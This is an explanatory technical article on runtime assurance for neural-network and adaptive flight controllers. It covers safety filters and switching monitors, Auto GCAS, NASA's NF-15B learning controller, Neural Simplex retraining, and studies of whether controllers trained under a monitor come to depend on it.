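The table shows how high the drone would climb if the monitor acted at an indicated 115.4 m and one of the other assumptions was wrong.

| What is wrong | Highest point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120.0 m |
| Altimeter reads 2 m too low | 122.0 m |
| Response takes 0.6 s | 121.5 m |
| Heavy load reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 121.0 m |
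| Network accelerates upwards at 4 m/s² during the delay | 121.9 m |

None of these violations requires a mistake in the monitor's code. The last one is easy to overlook. The network still controls the drone during the delay, and the guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the network does, so 115.4 m is safe only if something else, such as the autopilot, prevents the drone from climbing faster than 5 m/s.

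The calculation also assumes that a recovery exists. A drone with four rotors can stop and hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its recovery might end with it flying in a circle, which needs enough clear airspace. A failed motor could leave no possible recovery.

At 5 m/s, the delay, braking distance and altimeter error together take up 6.6 m of airspace. The drone can recover most of this by slowing down. At 1 m/s the monitor doesn't have to take over until 117.6 m, and in level flight the drone can use everything up to 118 m. A cruder monitor that ignored speed and always took over at 113.4 m would be simpler to verify, but it would permanently close the top 5.5 per cent of the legal airspace. Other rules require far larger margins. For example, a drone may have to start turning miles away from an intruder to remain well clear.

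Many limits have no simple formula for the switching point. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery many times a second from the aircraft's current state, and step in when the recovery would only just succeed. Yun and colleagues used the same technique to find the permitted commands for their constraint layer. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. Calculating the safe set before flight, where practical, avoids this problem.

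### Switching and filtering

A switching monitor leaves the network's command alone until the last moment, then gives the recovery controller full control. It also needs a rule for when to hand control back. If it does so as soon as the drone is below the threshold, the network may immediately make the drone climb again, and control will pass rapidly back and forth. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out motors and control surfaces. A latched monitor avoids it by keeping the recovery controller in charge until the drone meets a separate condition, such as being 5 m below the threshold.

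A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to the command that will keep the aircraft safe. Each time the network issues a command $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{B}_i(x,u) + \alpha_i\big(B_i(x)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every limit } i.$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's state, and each condition is a barrier condition like the one that slowed the drone's climb near its ceiling. The calculation is the same kind the constraint layer does, but it runs outside the network.

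Suppose the network commands the drone's vertical acceleration $u$. The filter then has to leave room for braking, so a suitable $B$ is the distance to the ceiling minus the distance needed to stop:

$$B = (120 - z) - \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

With $\alpha(B) = B$, the barrier condition for a climbing drone becomes

$$u \le 4\left(\frac{B}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table compares this filter with a switch for a drone climbing at 5 m/s, ignoring delays and sensor errors.

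| Height | Highest acceleration the filter permits | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 1.5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 111.9 m | 0 | Nothing |
| 115 m | −2.5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 116.9 m | −4 m/s² (full braking) | Brakes fully |

The filter gives a smoother flight but intervenes earlier. At 115 m the drone could safely keep climbing at 5 m/s for another moment, but the filter slows it down. A larger multiple of $B$ for $\alpha$ would delay the intervention and make the braking more abrupt.

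In this example the filter can always find an allowed command, because full braking satisfies the condition whenever $B$ is at least zero. With several limits, there may be no command that satisfies them all, so the filter needs a fallback. It also has to solve an optimisation problem during flight, and the software that solves it must be as trustworthy as the rest of the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers may prefer simpler methods for aircraft with limited computing power. Pilots also tend to trust a familiar recovery manoeuvre more than an unfamiliar one.

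### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a switching monitor that entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground in a digital terrain map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

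In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to less than 8,000 ft in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count of saves, at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the current total may be higher. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

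More air forces are adopting the technology. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a system that takes over before a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

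The designers worked hard to avoid unnecessary interventions, ranking "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, which removes all its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to learn when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. The designers concluded that it would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Before the system entered service, the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

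Pilots can also override a recovery or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The requirements rule out automatic recoveries when the aircraft is landing, refuelling in the air or flying too slowly, or when a supporting system has failed. These exclusions prevent harmful interventions, but they also leave the aircraft without automatic recovery in those situations.

This record shows that a monitor can wait until the last moment and still save the aircraft. However, avoiding the ground suits a monitor unusually well, because the ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is almost always the right response. Other aircraft are harder to avoid. AFRL developed a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions and flight-tested it in 2017, but the data link it used to exchange positions with other aircraft was unsuitable for regular service. AFRL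 later described the lack of a suitable link as the one technical gap holding the system back.

Trained pilots also need rescuing very rarely, and a network might need it much more often. A common target in commercial aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a monitor succeeds in 98 of every 100 emergencies, the network can cause at most one emergency every 20 million hours to meet that target. If the monitor fails only once in 100,000 emergencies, the limit is still one emergency every 10,000 hours. The network can therefore be opaque, but it must still rarely cause emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that RTA should not replace all confidence in the main controller.

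### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Cofer's slides describe a test in which the untrusted controller was a neural network. It used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the estimate guided the steering. To try to make the networks behave unsafely, engineers at Collins Aerospace trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

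The trusted system estimated the same distance in three conventional ways. Its preferred monitor used satellite-navigation speed measurements. If those were unavailable or less accurate, a computer-vision program looked for the painted line. If neither was available, a third monitor calculated the position from the aircraft's acceleration, starting from the last good estimate.

The monitors predicted how far the aircraft would be from the centreline by the time it could stop. The system then allowed normal speed, slowed the aircraft or halted it, depending on the prediction. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. This avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway, which are also a hazard. The engineers used a formal specification to generate the software that chose the monitor and the response, along with a proof that the software was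 correct.

In the runs Cofer presents, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The slides give no failure rate, and recovery was easy in this test because an aircraft on the ground can stop. The monitors estimate the same distance as the network, but Cofer argues that the network adds accuracy, performance and efficiency, while the monitors only have to be good enough to keep the aircraft on the pavement.

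*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes flight-simulator tests of a similar taxiing network from many starting positions and headings. With a limit of 30 ft from the centreline, almost every run failed. At 40 ft about half succeeded, and with a large enough limit all did. A monitor set at 30 ft would therefore have stopped nearly every run, but one set too high would let the aircraft leave the runway. Runs that started left of the centreline also succeeded much more often than those that started right of it, which could point to a gap in the training data, the camera's position or the design of the steering controller.

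He and colleagues also avoided false alarms by adding a waiting period. One of their rules raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts about ten seconds. But an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and pointing 10 degrees off course would drift nearly 9 m sideways in that time. Designers therefore have to count the waiting period as part of the monitor's delay when they calculate the switching point.

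### A learned wingman with a collision and boundary filter

A monitor also adds new ways for the system to fail. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in a planned flight test called Have Leash. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A safety filter would keep the two aircraft apart and the wingman inside the test range.

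The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet with two further layers of protection. A second monitor would disconnect the experiment if the aircraft exceeded limits on values such as speed, bank angle or acceleration, and a human safety pilot could take over at any time.

The analysis lists the signals that pass between people, aircraft and software, and examines what would happen if each one was missing, wrong, early or late, or lasted too long. For example, if the leader reports the wrong position, the filter could steer the wingman towards the leader while calculating that the distance is safe. Under the requirements, both aircraft must therefore check whether reported values are plausible. The leader must also measure all the values in a report at the same moment, because a new position combined with an old speed could give a false prediction.

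The filter can keep the wingman inside its safe set only if the wingman starts there. If the filter is switched on when the wingman is already rushing towards the boundary, it may be too late for any command to stop it. The system must therefore check the wingman's position and speed before each test starts. If the crew changes the boundary during the flight, they must do so while the safety pilot is flying.

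The filter can also conflict with the second monitor. An abrupt turn to avoid the leader could exceed the monitor's acceleration limit, and the monitor would then disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre. Engineers must either build the monitor's limits into the filter or leave enough margin between the filter and the monitor.

The filter doesn't enforce every rule. The wingman should avoid the leader's jet wash and stay where the safety pilot can see the leader, but brief violations of either rule may be harmless. The plan is to train the network to follow these two rules and let the safety pilot judge any violations, so the crew has to know that the filter won't prevent them.

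If the filter fails, control switches automatically to the safety pilot. An uncrewed wingman would need a trusted recovery controller in the pilot's place. The study also leaves open how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. It shows what engineers must get right before the flight but provides no evidence of how well the filter would work.

### When the monitor has to judge what a camera sees

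The drone's monitor can rely on an altimeter, but a vision-based landing system may have no separate measurement of where the runway is. If the network gets the position wrong, a monitor that uses the network's estimate will check the wrong position. The monitor must therefore test whether the estimate is plausible.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues built a check of this kind in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025). Their network finds the four corners of a runway in an image. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these corners and the runway's known dimensions. The network also predicts its likely error in each corner coordinate, as a standard deviation $\sigma$.

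These predictions were nearly right on images similar to the training data, although the standard deviations needed to be about 20 per cent larger. But on unfamiliar images, a network can be badly wrong and still predict a small error, so Valentin and colleagues don't rely on the predicted uncertainty alone.

Instead, they adapted a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits all four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If the network's corners don't fit the shape of the runway, some of them will be far from where they should be. The check adds up the differences $r_i$, each measured against its predicted error:

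$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six of them, which leaves only two to reveal an error. If everything is working, $q$ exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$, so a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per thousand images. The network processes at least 30 images a second, so if the errors in successive images were independent, there would be a false alarm about every 33 seconds. A practical system would need a higher threshold or several alarms in a row, and both would make it slower or less likely to detect a real fault.

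As printed, the algorithm rejects an image when $q$ has a high probability density, which would discard the good images. The explanation and results indicate the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position could match both that mistake and the two correct corners at the near end, so $q$ was large. Valentin and colleagues then introduced the same error across their validation set of 1,261 images, and the resulting values of $q$ were clearly separate from those for the network's normal predictions. This is a good result for one large error, but it doesn't show how well the check detects smaller or different ones. Valentin and colleagues write that the system still needs testing on real-world images.

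The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If all four corners shift in the same way, they may still form a plausible runway seen from the wrong position. For example, if an airport has two parallel runways of the same size and the network finds the wrong one, the corners will match the expected shape and the aircraft will line up with the wrong runway. To catch this, the monitor needs information from outside the image, such as a satellite-navigation position.

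## Monitoring a controller that keeps learning in flight

Training fits a frozen controller to one version of the aircraft. If ice builds up on the wings, a load shifts or part of the tail jams, the same command produces a different movement, and a frozen controller cannot adjust its weights to compensate. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after its wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which left it too unstable for its control system to handle. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives this accident as an example of a sudden change that a learning controller might adjust to.

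If a controller is frozen before flight, engineers can train it only for the failures they anticipate. A controller that keeps learning in flight might also cope with failures nobody anticipated, though Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, call this a hypothesis. They assume that conventional control is good enough for normal flight, so learning helps mainly in abnormal conditions. Engineers also have the least test data for those conditions.

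### How long a proof survives

Suppose engineers have proved that a network never commands a climb faster than 4.8 m/s when the drone is at 110 m, where its limit is 5 m/s. The property holds with a margin of 0.2 m/s. Suppose also that the command changes by at most 4 m/s for each unit of change in the weights. The proof then survives a total weight change of

$$\frac{0.2}{4} = 0.05$$

and no more. Beyond that the network may still obey the limit, but the proof no longer shows it. If every update moves the weights by 0.001 in the same direction, the proof lapses after 50 updates. The learning controller on NASA's F-15 updated its weights 80 times a second, and at that rate 50 updates take about 0.6 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof for VerticalCAS took 175 hours of processor time, so nobody could repeat such a proof after every update.

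Engineers could preserve the proof by stopping the learning once the weights had moved by 0.05. Or they could freeze the proven network and let a second network add a correction of at most 0.2 m/s, which would keep the command within its limit whatever the second network learned. But such a small correction would help little after serious damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a simulated failure in which one of the F-15's two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces, jammed. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

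Damage can undermine a proof even if the weights stay the same. A closed-loop proof relies on a model of how the aircraft moves, and a jammed stabilator makes that model wrong.

Run-time assurance avoids part of this problem because its safety argument doesn't depend on the network's weights. However, if the controller keeps learning, the monitor also has to limit how far and how fast it can change, and predict whether a change will endanger the aircraft. After a takeover, the monitor must determine whether the network can safely resume control.

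### The 1967 X-15 accident

Adaptive controllers are older than neural-network flight control. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains, which determine how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 ft and Mach 5.2. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, and it drifted off its heading and began to spin. Adams recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. As the air grew thicker, the adaptive controller made the aircraft oscillate. It broke up, killing Adams.

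Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller made the aircraft oscillate after Adams had regained control, though it did not cause the original electrical fault. A monitor that checked only for a spin would have missed the oscillation.

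In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in a simulation with a detailed model of the original controller. They then used later theory to design a replacement that they describe as provably correct.

### Learning limits on NASA's F-15

The F-15's learning controller was much smaller than most modern networks. In the 2006 flights, it had 23 weights, divided between pitch, roll and yaw, and added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. In simplified form, each weight $W$ changed by

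$$\Delta W = -G\,\big(U B + L\,|U|\,W\big)\,\Delta t,$$

where $U$ is the error in the aircraft's response, $B$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $G$ sets the speed of learning and $\Delta t$ is 0.0125 seconds. The first term reduces the error. The term with $L$ pulls the weight back towards zero so that it cannot grow indefinitely.

NASA's engineers capped the size of each weight and made the network ignore any error inside a dead zone. To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no faults in the aircraft, and added 20 per cent to the errors they observed. The network should therefore have learned little during normal flight.

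The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers also had to prepare for a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface quickly to one side and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes a monitor that returned control to the conventional system when the aircraft exceeded limits on values such as speed, angle and acceleration. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

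The engineers then added a floating limiter, which monitors the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It places a slowly moving window around the command and follows it. Inside the window, the command can change at full speed. If it keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where learning stops and the command can move only as fast as the window. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional system takes over. This limiter held the simulated pitch-up fault to about 2.3 g.

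A large, sustained command can mean that the network is faulty, but it may also be what a damaged aircraft needs. The engineers therefore let the window move faster after a simulated failure. In pitch, with the stabilator jammed in its normal position, the window could move 50 times as fast for the first three seconds and 90 times as fast after that. They could do this because they had introduced the failure themselves and knew its type and size. After real damage, another system would first have to detect and identify the problem.

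Even with these adjustments, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network almost immediately in simulations of the most severe failures, when the network would have helped most. Larson and colleagues overcame this by using recorded inputs from human pilots instead of scripted ones, because the pilots compensated better for the reduced stability.

### What happened when the F-15 learned in flight

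To test the network, the engineers made the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. They measured its phase margin, which is how many more degrees of a cycle the control response could lag before the aircraft became unstable. Designers commonly aim for about 45 degrees.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
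|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

Learning made little difference with the mildest change but restored almost all the lost phase margin with the most severe one. However, the method for calculating it assumes a controller that doesn't change. Bosworth therefore fixed the weights at their average values during each test, so the figures with learning are for an approximation of the controller that flew.

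The weights also kept changing when the pilot repeated a test at the −1.5 setting, and one reached its limit. The aircraft matched its intended response more closely, but the control loop became more sensitive, which reduced its safety margin at higher frequencies. The learning rule reduced tracking error but did not measure stability, so it would have responded to the smaller margin only once the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggests including stability margin in the learning rule.

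With a jammed stabilator, the network improved the pitch response but introduced the tendency towards roll oscillations described earlier. One of the two test pilots rated sideways control at 7 for two of the three failures, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to a weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Another weight could have corrected the roll response by moving from −0.15 to −0.5, but it barely changed because the roll errors were inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would have let that weight adapt, but might have made the network overreact to small errors.

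The pilots were adapting too. With the stabilator jammed and without the network, one pilot's rating for closing in on the lead aircraft improved from 6 on the first attempt to 3 on a later day. This left less for the network to improve and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

In summary slides, Bosworth reports that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. These results are reassuring about the network, but they mean that the evidence that the monitor could contain a hardover comes from simulation.

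### Anticipating a bad update

A monitor may be able to detect a problem from the weights before it affects the flight. NASA's control room displayed the F-15's network weights on live charts. In Larson and colleagues' simulator tests with no failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout, although they remained too small to matter. A monitor could stop the network's learning when it detects such a trend. It could also compare recent sensor readings with the training data, since a growing difference suggests that the aircraft or its surroundings have changed.

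A monitor can also measure the network's confidence. One method runs the network several times with different units randomly switched off, and another compares several networks trained on different samples of the data. If the answers vary widely, the situation is probably unfamiliar. But learning changes the network that produces the measure, so an alarm threshold chosen before the flight may no longer be suitable.

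The monitor can also predict where the aircraft might go. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) propose calculating before flight how far a drone could travel from different starting speeds and accelerations, typically over 5 to 20 seconds. In flight, the monitor would look up the result and check it against closed areas and obstacles. If only the current command is available, the prediction would be based on the assumption that either this command continues or control stops altogether, but a controller that has just learned something new might issue a different command.

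The certificate check by Henzinger and colleagues is better suited to a learning controller because its prediction doesn't depend on the network's weights. To warn $h$ seconds ahead when observations arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds, the monitor must predict $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead and finish each check within $\varepsilon$ seconds. For example, if the fail-safe needs 4 seconds and observations arrive every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must predict 4.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

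### Neural Simplex: retraining while another controller flies

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) does not train the network while it is in control. The network's weights stay fixed until it outputs a command after which the recovery controller might be unable to save the vehicle. The recovery controller then takes over, and the network retrains in the background until it is allowed to resume control.

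They tested this on a simulated ground rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s². The rover had to stay 0.2 m from obstacles, with another 0.01 m for gaps between its sensors. At speed $v$, the recovery controller needs at least

$$0.2 + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.01\ \text{m}$$

to stop safely, which is 0.41 m at top speed. Before each command takes effect, the monitor simulates the next 0.1 seconds. If the command would leave the rover with too little room, the recovery controller brakes instead.

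During retraining, the network still outputs commands, but they don't control the rover. The software simulates each command for a single time step and calculates a reward. The reward is -20,000 points for a command that would trigger a takeover and 10,000 for reaching the target. Phan and colleagues also added random variations to the commands so that the network could learn from a wider range of them. These variations could not endanger the rover because it never carried them out.

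The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between 0.41 and 0.81 m prevents rapid switching between controllers, but the network can regain control without having learned anything. For other systems, Phan and colleagues used a stricter test. They simulated the retrained network for several steps and returned control to it only if it would not trigger another takeover in that time.

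The recovery controller took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested saved versions of the network without the recovery controller, starting each version from the same 1,000 positions.

| Retraining updates | Runs that would have triggered a takeover | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
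|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Retraining on situations the rover had met worked better than 3 million more steps of the original training. But all the runs used the same 12 obstacles, so the improvement might be smaller in a new place.

Neural Simplex guarantees that the rover stays safe throughout retraining if the sensors, the model of the rover's motion and the recovery controller all work as assumed. It doesn't guarantee that the network will improve. More runs timed out after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than before retraining, and even the final network would have needed rescuing in 8 of 1,000 runs.

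The assumptions about the model are a particular problem after damage. If a damaged motor weakens a drone's braking, for example, the monitor will act too late, as it would with an unexpectedly heavy load. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system for future work.

One alternative is to learn from what the vehicle does under the recovery controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers this method because it needs no simulation. If the aircraft is damaged, the method would also provide data on how it now behaves. But the data cover only the recovery controller's commands, so they don't directly show what the network's proposed commands would have done.

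Another way to recover is to restore an earlier set of weights. This is quick, and any proof about those weights applies again if the aircraft itself hasn't changed. But if the network was adapting to real damage, restoring the old weights also removes any useful adjustments it had made.

Frequent takeovers can also prevent the aircraft from completing its mission. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026), a master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, examines this trade-off in simulated flights between waypoints. It measures safety compliance, mission success and how much computation the monitor needs, in normal conditions and with disturbances.

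### Repairing a controller and its certificate

Monitored failures can also be used as training data between flights. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, retrained a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The drone had one network for control and another for its safety certificate, the function $B$ that should stay at or above zero as long as the drone is safe.

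A simple monitor would record only collisions. Yu and colleagues also recorded states in which $B$ fell below zero or decreased faster than the certificate allows. To estimate how quickly $B$ was changing, the monitor compared its values at two successive observations:

$$\dot{B} \approx \frac{B(x_{n+1}) - B(x_n)}{t_{n+1} - t_n}.$$

This calculation doesn't need a model of how the drone moves, so in principle it could also work on a damaged aircraft. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 simulated flights, retrained both networks on the failures, and tested the result on 50 more flights.

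| | Time without a collision | Time with $B \ge 0$ | Time $B$ met the rate condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on collisions only | 96.61% | – | – |
| Retrained on certificate failures too | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |

Certificate failures were useful because they often occurred before a collision, so the training program could use them to locate where the drone had begun to go wrong. The simple monitor recorded only the outcome. A predictive version of the monitor, which estimated how soon a violation could occur, produced similar improvements.

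The final safety rate of 99.13 per cent is still far too low for a real drone. Each flight lasted about two minutes, so this rate means an average of about one second in collision per flight. The repaired certificate also failed its rate condition more than 9 per cent of the time, so it does not prove that the controller is safe.

Yu and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee and could make a controller worse, although this never happened in their experiments. They recommend it for controllers that already have a safety rate of at least 90 per cent. A controller on an aircraft that has just been damaged may not reach that rate.

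## Does a controller trained under a monitor learn the rule or lean on the monitor?

Phan and colleagues' rover needed fewer rescues after its network was retrained with a penalty for triggering takeovers. Engineers can also run a safety filter during training without this penalty, which keeps the vehicle safe while the network explores. The network might then learn the rule from the filter's corrections, or it might learn to fly as if there were no rule and be safe only while the filter is running.

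If the network learns the rule, engineers could use the filter in training and leave it off the aircraft. If it doesn't, the aircraft needs a working filter. The table shows the possible combinations.

| Filter in training | Filter in service | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The network has never flown with the corrections |
| Yes | Yes | The network may need constant correction |
| Yes | No | Nothing catches the violations that remain |

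### How dependence arises

In the earlier example, the drone is at 110 m. The network proposes a climb of 8 m/s, and the filter reduces this to 5 m/s. The network receives the same reward as if it had proposed 5 m/s, so training does not push it toward the lower speed. If the engineers then remove the filter, the drone climbs at 8 m/s. It needs 12.8 m to stop from that speed, so it will reach 122.8 m even if it brakes fully at once.

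The filter also restricts the network's training data. If the drone never exceeds its altitude ceiling in training, the data contain no examples of flight above the ceiling or of how to return below it.

The usual remedy is to penalize the network whenever the filter has to act, as is done with a constraint layer inside the network. Another is to record the corrected command in the training data as if the network had produced it.

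### Testing 880 controllers with and without a monitor

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out when a controller comes to depend on its monitor. Many earlier comparisons had given the safer training method easier starting positions or more careful tuning, and when the team corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They therefore repeated each set-up with ten random seeds and tested every finished controller 100 times, both with and without a monitor.

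One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The others were to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions, starting 100 to 150 m away and arriving at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell during the approach, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. The table shows results for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a monitor that simulates the recovery before deciding whether to intervene.

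| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the controllers clearly depended on the monitor. The penalty reduced the dependence without removing it. With different random seeds, the same set-up could produce a controller that needed the monitor or one that didn't. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training under a monitor always carries this risk.

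Success rates can hide a controller's reliance on its monitor. Removing a different monitor, which used a safe set defined in advance, hardly changed how often the controllers docked in two dimensions, but it greatly changed how fast some of them flew. The next table gives the results without the monitor.

| Training | Docked | Violations per attempt | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 47% | 132 | 261 |
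| No monitor, penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Monitor, corrected commands recorded | 0% | 18 | 18 |

Controllers trained under the monitor without a penalty docked 83 per cent of the time, but they broke the limits on about two-thirds of their steps. They had learned no more about the speed limit than controllers trained with no safety measures. Adding the penalty improved compliance, with or without a monitor. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that a good reward function generally mattered more than safe exploration.

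Recording the corrected commands failed badly with PPO. Even on the easy pendulum task, controllers trained this way lasted an average of only 65 of the 200 steps without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the monitor intervened so often near the limits that the controllers never explored alternatives. The same technique worked on the pendulum with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that explores more widely. SAC's docking results are less informative because its controllers almost never docked in this test. The environment's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

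Training with a switching monitor generally produced better controllers than training with a filter that makes small corrections, probably because the switching monitor does not intervene until the last moment. So the filter's gentler interventions, which make flight smoother in service, can be a disadvantage in training.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to remove the filter after training. They work on humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and whose noisy sensors make a filter hard to use. Their method combines a filter in training with a penalty for needing it. For the drone below its ceiling, the penalty would be

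$$r = \min(0,\ a h - v) + e^{-(v - v_{\text{safe}})^2/\sigma^2} - 1,$$

where $v$ is the proposed climb speed, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the filter's corrected speed and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the second part grows. At 110 m, with $\sigma = 0.5$, a proposal of 8 m/s scores −3 for breaking the barrier condition and almost −1 for differing from the corrected command. A proposal of 4 m/s scores zero.

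They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or randomly placed obstacles. The penalty had a weight of 100, while progress towards the goal earned at most 20 points per step. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments.

| Training | With filter in the test | Without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
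| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The controller trained only with the filter succeeded almost every time while the filter was running. Without the filter, it failed in most environments and did worse than the controller trained with neither measure, so training under the filter had left it less able to avoid obstacles than ordinary trial and error would have.

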